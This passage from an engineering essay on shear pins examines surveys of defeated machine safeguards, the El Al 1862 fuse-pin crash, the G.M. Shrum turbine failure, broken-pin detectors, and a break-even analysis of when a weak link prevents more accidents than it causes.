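The 37% figure is less certain than later accounts suggest, because it is an average of opinions rather than a count of devices in a representative sample of factories. The 202 machines can't confirm it, because inspectors recorded only machines with a defeated device, and a bridged door switch is easier to spot than a software change. The HVBG's own announcement, on the DGUV website, nevertheless presented the estimate as "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines". KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) says the study "has shown" that around 37% of devices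 are defeated.

The figure also can't be applied to shear pins, because a guard door gets in the operator's way on every job, whereas a sound pin goes unnoticed for months. A pin that breaks every twelve days is more like the door, and its owner has the same reason to get rid of it.

Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, still called the 2006 work the only systematic study of the subject. A newer online survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, polled 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. Most thought the problem had declined over the past decade.

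That apparent improvement on 37% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the newer survey covered all industries and counted machines instead of devices. In wood and metal processing, the sector closest to the original study and to a sawmill, the estimate was 39.6%. Respondents also found the survey through trade fairs, journals and social media, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Together, the surveys give little reason to think that metalworkers have changed their habits.

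Respondents named clearing faults most often, at 63%, ahead of setting up and repairs. In Britain, HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* found that workers at computer-controlled machine tools commonly defeated interlocks to set up the machine, test a program or clear metal shavings. Replacing a shear pin is similar to these jobs because production has already stopped and somebody is waiting.

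Managers' attitudes seem to matter too. In the newer German survey, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines at companies where managers tolerated the practice, and on 22.9% at companies where they didn't. Defeated safeguards had led to accidents at 36.8% of the companies with tolerant managers and 17.9% of the others. These are correlations based on people's recollections, and a company with badly designed machines might have both more tolerant managers and more accidents.

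KANBrief recommends that designers first reduce the incentive to defeat a device, then make it harder to defeat, and finally detect when someone has done it. At the mill, the first step means replacing bolts before fatigue weakens them and keeping spares of the right grade beside the saw. A maker could take the second step by using a pin size that hardware shops don't stock, although an owner with a drill could get round that.

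The third could be done on the electric mill with its existing speed sensor. If a jam slows the blade and motor together at 600 radians per second squared, the rotor alone puts about 1,600 newton-metres through the bolts. Grade 2 bolts should break before the torque gets that high, so if the motor and blade are still connected afterwards, someone has probably fitted the wrong bolts.

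## Accidents caused by the lost connection

The nuisance trips in sawmills and light aircraft mostly led to lost time and a replaced pin. In two larger machines, a cargo aircraft and a hydroelectric turbine, a fatigued pin probably broke under an ordinary load, and the disconnection itself led to an accident.

### The engine that hit its neighbour

The engines of a Boeing 747 hang from the wings on struts called pylons. Hollow steel "fuse pins" connect each pylon to the wing. Boeing made the pins weaker than the fittings around them so that in an extreme overload, such as a crash landing, the engine would break away without tearing open a fuel tank in the wing.

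Boeing assumed that a lost engine would fall clear or pass over the wing. Engines had come off the older Boeing 707 many times without seriously damaging the wing or tanks, according to *El Al Flight 1862, 4X-AXG*, a case history from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The FAA had accepted Boeing's argument. The official accident report, the Netherlands Aviation Safety Board's *El Al Flight 1862* (1994), says Boeing never ran structural tests on the 747's pylon. Boeing's safety analysis covered overloads but not a pin that had already cracked.

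On 4 October 1992, El Al Flight 1862 took off from Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport with three crew, one passenger and 115 tonnes of cargo. Six minutes later, at about 6,500 feet, the inner engine on the right wing broke away and knocked off the outer engine. The wing lost much of its front edge around the two engines, and two of the aircraft's four hydraulic systems stopped working.

The first pin to break was probably one of two in the middle of the pylon. Nobody found it, so the investigators worked by elimination. The flight recorder showed no unusual load, and they found no evidence of a seized engine, a bird strike or a bomb. The most likely remaining explanation was that fatigue had weakened the pin until it broke in normal flight. The uneven load then tore the fitting around it and shifted to the second middle pin. Searchers recovered part of the second pin, which had a fatigue crack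 up to 4 mm deep around half of its inner circumference. When that pin broke too, the remaining connections could not hold the engine.

The pilots could not see the engines from the cockpit. They knew they had lost thrust on the right and reported an engine fire, but the recovered engines showed no trace of one. The warning system treated faults in both of an engine's sensor loops as a fire, so the alarm may have gone off because the loops tore when the engine broke away. People on yachts below radioed that the aircraft had lost engines, but their report never reached the controllers handling the flight.

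At 260 knots, the pilots needed full rudder and 60% to 70% of the available roll control to keep flying. As they slowed down to land, the damaged right wing produced less lift than the left, and extra power from the two left engines pushed the aircraft further to the right. Eight minutes after losing the engines, it rolled over and crashed into an 11-storey apartment building in the Bijlmermeer district. The investigators thought a safe landing had been "highly improbable, if not virtually impossible".

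The accident killed 47 people: the three crew, the passenger and 43 people on the ground. Some accounts, such as LingQ's *Een reconstructie van de Bijlmerramp*, give the total as 43, but the official report gives that figure for deaths on the ground only.

### Why inspection didn't catch the crack

The Netherlands Aviation Safety Board found the pylon's design and certification "inadequate to provide the required level of safety", and concluded that the inspection system had also failed.

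Airlines had been finding cracks in this type of pin since the late 1970s. From 1979 the FAA required an inspection every 2,500 flight hours. It later let owners either fit a new type of pin and stop inspecting, or keep the old pins and inspect them indefinitely. The El Al aircraft was one of the few that still had the old type. The new pins could crack too, and by September 1992 airlines had reported 14 cracked ones in the same position.

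The last ultrasonic inspection took place 257 flights before the accident. Boeing calculated that the crack in the recovered pin was 3.6 mm deep by then, well over the 2.2 mm that the test should detect. El Al replied that the crack might have grown quickly only after the neighbouring fitting failed, and so might have been too small to find at the inspection. The Dutch aerospace laboratory examined the marks on the metal but could not determine which explanation was right.

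Similar accidents had already happened. In December 1991, a China Airlines 747 lost both of its right-hand engines and crashed in Taiwan. In March 1992, a 707 over France lost two engines when one broke off and hit the other, but the crew landed safely. That accident, six months before the Amsterdam crash, ended the 707's good record, on which Boeing had based its assumption.

A month after the crash, the FAA gave airlines 30 days to replace the old pins. In 1995 it ordered stronger pylons for every 747. The new pylons still have fuse pins, but these are meant to protect the fuel tank when an engine hits the ground. In flight, the engine should stay on even if one of its attachments fails completely. I think this is a better use of a weak link, because it releases the engine only when losing it is safer than keeping it.

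### Twenty-three minutes at G.M. Shrum

G.M. Shrum is an underground hydroelectric station in British Columbia with ten turbines. In unit 3, a ring of 24 pivoting gates controls how much water reaches the runner, the wheel the water turns. An automatic controller called a governor opens and closes all the gates together to keep the power output at its setting. Each gate has a shear pin in its linkage, so if debris jams one gate, its pin breaks and the others can still move.

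On 2 March 2008 a pin broke, and 23 minutes later an operator shut down a wrecked turbine. The technical report in BC Hydro's 2009 application to its regulator, *Gordon M. Shrum Units 1 to 5 Turbine Replacement Project*, reconstructs what probably happened. The table gives gate opening as a percentage of the full travel of the hydraulic drive that moves the gates.

| Time | In the turbine | Power output | Gate opening |
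|---|---|---|---|
| 05:05:00 | Pin 11 breaks and gate 11 swings nearly shut. Its lever hits the next one and breaks pin 12. | Falls from 254 to 237 MW | The governor raises it from 71% to 84% in 87 seconds, restoring 254 MW |
| 05:10:54 | Two gates are still nearly shut | 262 MW | 97% |
| 05:14:12 | Pins 13 and 14 break, and the runner starts rubbing on the ring around it | Falls to 247 MW, then settles at 252 | 97% |
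| 05:22:12 | The runner breaks up, and the remaining gates slam shut | Falls from 259 to 13 MW, then settles at 55 | 93% |
| 05:27:12 | All 24 pins have broken | No response to the drive | Moves to 45%, then back to 97% |
| 05:28:30 | An operator triggers an emergency shutdown | Zero | – |
| 05:39:18 | The runner stops | Zero | – |

When a pin breaks, the water pushes its gate nearly shut. The freed lever then hits the next lever if that gate is more than 20.5 degrees open, and the gates were at 21.5 degrees. BC Hydro calculated that friction between the levers would put only 48% of the breaking load on the second pin, and so concluded that the impact had broken that pin.

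With four adjacent gates nearly shut, the pressure on that side of the runner dropped and the runner moved towards them. Pieces about 1.8 metres across broke off three blades. Two of the pieces probably jammed between the runner and the gates, where they smashed the blades' edges and forced the other gates shut.

It is harder to judge how much the governor contributed to the damage. The first two pins broke before it had restored the power, and BC Hydro attributes the damage mainly to the long run with four gates closed. But the governor's response masked the loss of power. After a change of control mode, the gates opened further to meet higher demand, and pin 13 broke only once they were almost fully open.

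BC Hydro also considered debris from the reservoir, a newly installed part of the generator, and fatigue in the blades as possible causes. The physical evidence best supports the broken pins as the cause. Pin 11 had fatigue marks, and steel had rubbed off the runner only between gates 11 and 14. Those four gates also lacked the impact damage that the other 20 had on their inner edges, presumably because the four were already shut when the blades broke.

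Pin 11 should not have been in use. The plant replaced its pins at least every two years, but this one was stamped January 2002, and pins in the storeroom with the same date were tagged "Do Not Use - Emergency Only". Someone may have fitted it after one of three earlier breaks in 2006 and 2007, though BC Hydro could not establish why.

The repair cost about 27 million Canadian dollars, and the turbine returned to service on 5 May 2009, after 14 months. The repair figure excludes the value of the lost electricity. BC Hydro estimates that other outages on these turbines cost at least $250,000 a week, which would add about $15 million over 61 weeks.

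### The breaks that did no harm

Shear-pin failures had forced unit 3 out of service 23 times between 1977 and 2007. The turbine could start, stop and produce full power with one pin broken, and it once ran that way for 52 hours. A pin had broken at high power twice before, but both times the gates were less than 20 degrees open, so the levers could not collide.

In December 2001, two adjacent pins broke in unit 1 on three occasions, each time with the gates open more than 20.5 degrees. The first stage of the unit 3 accident had therefore happened three times on a turbine of the same design. None of those breaks wrecked the turbine, which may have made the next one seem less urgent.

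Eight of unit 3's 23 failures came after May 2005, when BC Hydro equipped it to run as a synchronous condenser. In this mode the generator spins to steady the grid's voltage without producing power. The unit's starts, stops and changes of mode rose from 50 to 150 a year to more than 300. Bawa and colleagues similarly blamed unsteady running for the pin failures at Shiroro.

### Where the load goes after a break

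A passive cut-out limits the load through one joint, and when it breaks, other parts may have to carry more. The 747's fuse pins were meant to keep an overload from reaching the fuel tank, but they couldn't control where a loose engine went. At Shrum, each pin protected one gate's linkage, but the broken pins put an uneven load on the runner that no pin limited.

The same thing can happen on a small scale in the example mill. Its two shear bolts sit on opposite sides of the shaft, so their sideways forces cancel. If fatigue breaks one of them at full load, the other has to transmit all 527 newton-metres at a radius of 40 mm:

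527 / 0.040 ≈ 13,200 newtons, or 13.2 kN

The surviving bolt breaks at 15.1 kN, so it would hold for the moment. But the joint would also push the shaft sideways with 13.2 kN, which the bearings didn't have to resist before. One bolt can transmit only about 605 newton-metres and the mill's daily peak averages 750, so the surviving bolt would soon break too and disconnect the blade. At Shrum, by contrast, the other pins held and let a damaged turbine keep running.

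A controller that doesn't know about the break can add to the load. Many feedback controllers keep increasing their command for as long as the output stays below its target:

command = K × (the sum of all past errors)

K is a fixed number, and each error is the target minus the measured output. Normally the output catches up with the target and the command stops growing. If a broken connection keeps the output low, the command climbs to its limit. Shrum's governor made up for the first two closed gates, but this was worse in one respect because the power reading returned to normal while the fault remained.

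No learning was involved, so hand-written rules are no protection against this.

A vibration alarm wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because the measured vibration at the turbine bearing fell from 1.5 to 0.24 thousandths of an inch when the first pins broke at Shrum. BC Hydro thinks the uneven water pressure pushed the shaft steadily to one side, which reduced its usual wobble.

### Detecting a broken pin

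BC Hydro lists the lack of a broken-pin detector among the factors that contributed significantly to the accident, along with the design of the runner and the gate mechanism. The Bureau of Reclamation says such detectors are uncommon in the industry. Operators used to staff its plants day and night and listen for a pin breaking, but most of the plants now have nobody on site at weekends.

One kind of detector is a wire set in epoxy in a hole drilled through the pin. When the pin breaks, it cuts the wire, which opens a circuit and triggers an alarm. The other kind feeds compressed air into a hole in the pin, and a switch detects the drop in pressure when the pin breaks. Both require specially made pins, and with the first kind, each replacement pin needs a new wire.

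Both can also give false alarms. Moving machinery snags the cables and hoses, and water, oil and grease damage the connectors. A loose fitting or cracked hose can leak enough air to look like a broken pin. The Bureau of Reclamation also lists a slight crack in the pin as a source of false alarms, but I would call that alarm a useful warning, since a leaking pin has probably begun to fail.

The Bureau of Reclamation wanted an acoustic sensor that would detect a crack in a shear pin before the pin broke. It wanted engineers to be able to reuse the sensor and fit it to any pin without drilling. The sensor would have to distinguish a small crack from the noise of a running turbine.

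The plant could also detect broken pins from measurements it already takes. In earlier failures at Shrum, one broken pin barely changed the power, but the gates had to open about 5% more to maintain it. Two adjacent broken pins cut the power by 13 to 17 MW and required about 10% more opening. A program could compare power with gate opening and raise an alarm when they no longer matched, although it would have to allow for changes in water level. Comparing the speeds of the mill's motor and blade is a similar check, but it can't reveal a single broken bolt while the other still turns the blade.

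A wire through the mill's bolts could detect that, but it would spin with the shaft at 540 revolutions a minute, so it would need a sliding contact or a radio link. Stopping the shaft and looking at the bolts before each day's work would be simpler for a small mill.

### Stopping the machine automatically

After the accident, BC Hydro's engineers recommended installing detectors that identify which pin has broken, and shutting down immediately whenever one breaks. Units 1 to 5 now have detectors.

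At $250,000 a week, an unnecessary six-hour stop costs about $9,000, so roughly 3,000 of them would equal the repair bill. If each of the 24 detectors gave a false alarm once in 20 years, there would be 1.2 unnecessary stops a year.

Stopping puts some load on the pins. Of unit 3's 12 most recent failures before the accident, ten happened during a start, a stop or a change of mode. But one or two extra stops would make little difference to a turbine that already goes through hundreds of these changes a year. I worry more that staff might disconnect a detector that kept giving false alarms, the way many factory workers disable guards that slow them down.

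Even a correct shutdown takes time. When Shrum's operator disconnected the generator, the runner sped up to 134% of its normal speed. It took almost 11 minutes to stop while a gate at the reservoir closed and the pipe drained. An aircraft that has lost an engine can't use a shutdown as a remedy.

The new turbines planned for Shrum therefore include a mechanical backup, a friction device that will keep a freed gate from closing fast enough to break the next pin. Like a hoist brake on the load side, it works after the pin breaks and doesn't depend on the detector or the governor.

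### When a pin prevents more harm than it causes

A shear pin is worth having, as far as accidents go, if it prevents more of them than it causes:

W × p × c × (1 − m) > N × q

The left side is the number of accidents prevented each year. As in the coverage formula, W is the number of dangerous commands a year, p is the share that the software misses, c is the coverage and m is the share of overloads that the pin misses. On the right side, N is the number of trips a year and q is the chance that a trip causes an accident.

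The inputs here are illustrative. With one dangerous command a year, p = 0.1, c = 0.3 and m = 0.01, the pin prevents about 0.03 accidents a year. If it trips 0.6 times a year, the two sides are equal when

q = 0.0297 / 0.6 ≈ 5%

The pin is therefore worthwhile if fewer than one trip in 20 causes an accident, assuming that the accidents it causes are as serious as those it prevents. (Wanted trips also disconnect the machine, but at 0.03 a year they hardly change the result.)

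The break-even point moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Case | Coverage (c) | Trips a year (N) | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm, with the inputs above | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% |
| One sound pair of bolts in its first year | 0.3 | 0.095 | 31% |
| Fatigued bolts that break every 12 days | 0.3 | 30 | 0.1% |
| Damage to the driveline only | 0.95 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Injuries only | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.3% |

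The last two rows suggest that the same bolts could protect the mill's arbor while slightly increasing the danger to the sawyer. A broken bolt in a blade drive seldom damages the machine, so the bolts should easily pass the 16% test. But they prevent so few injuries that they would cause more than they prevent if more than about one trip in 300 injured someone. That limit is hard to meet when each trip may leave a person freeing a half-cut log from a blade, especially if the carriage still has power.

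If the accidents the pin causes are on average ten times as severe as those it prevents, the 5% in the first row falls to 0.5%. For a pin between a hoist's brake and its drum, q is close to 1 during a lift. With the same inputs, the hoist would drop about 20 loads for every accident the pin prevented.

Unit 3 at Shrum had 24 recorded pin failures in about 31 years, including the one that wrecked it, which gives a rough estimate for q of 4%. This estimate relies on a single accident, and it is too high because the turbine was chosen for having had that accident. To break even, the pins would have had to prevent one equally costly accident in those 31 years. I doubt that they did, because each pin protects the linkage of a single gate, which should cost far less than $27 million to repair.

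The planned turbines will still have shear pins. Detectors and friction devices should reduce q, and replacing the pins every two years should reduce N. Unlike stronger pins, these measures don't raise the load at which a pin breaks, so the linkage keeps its protection.
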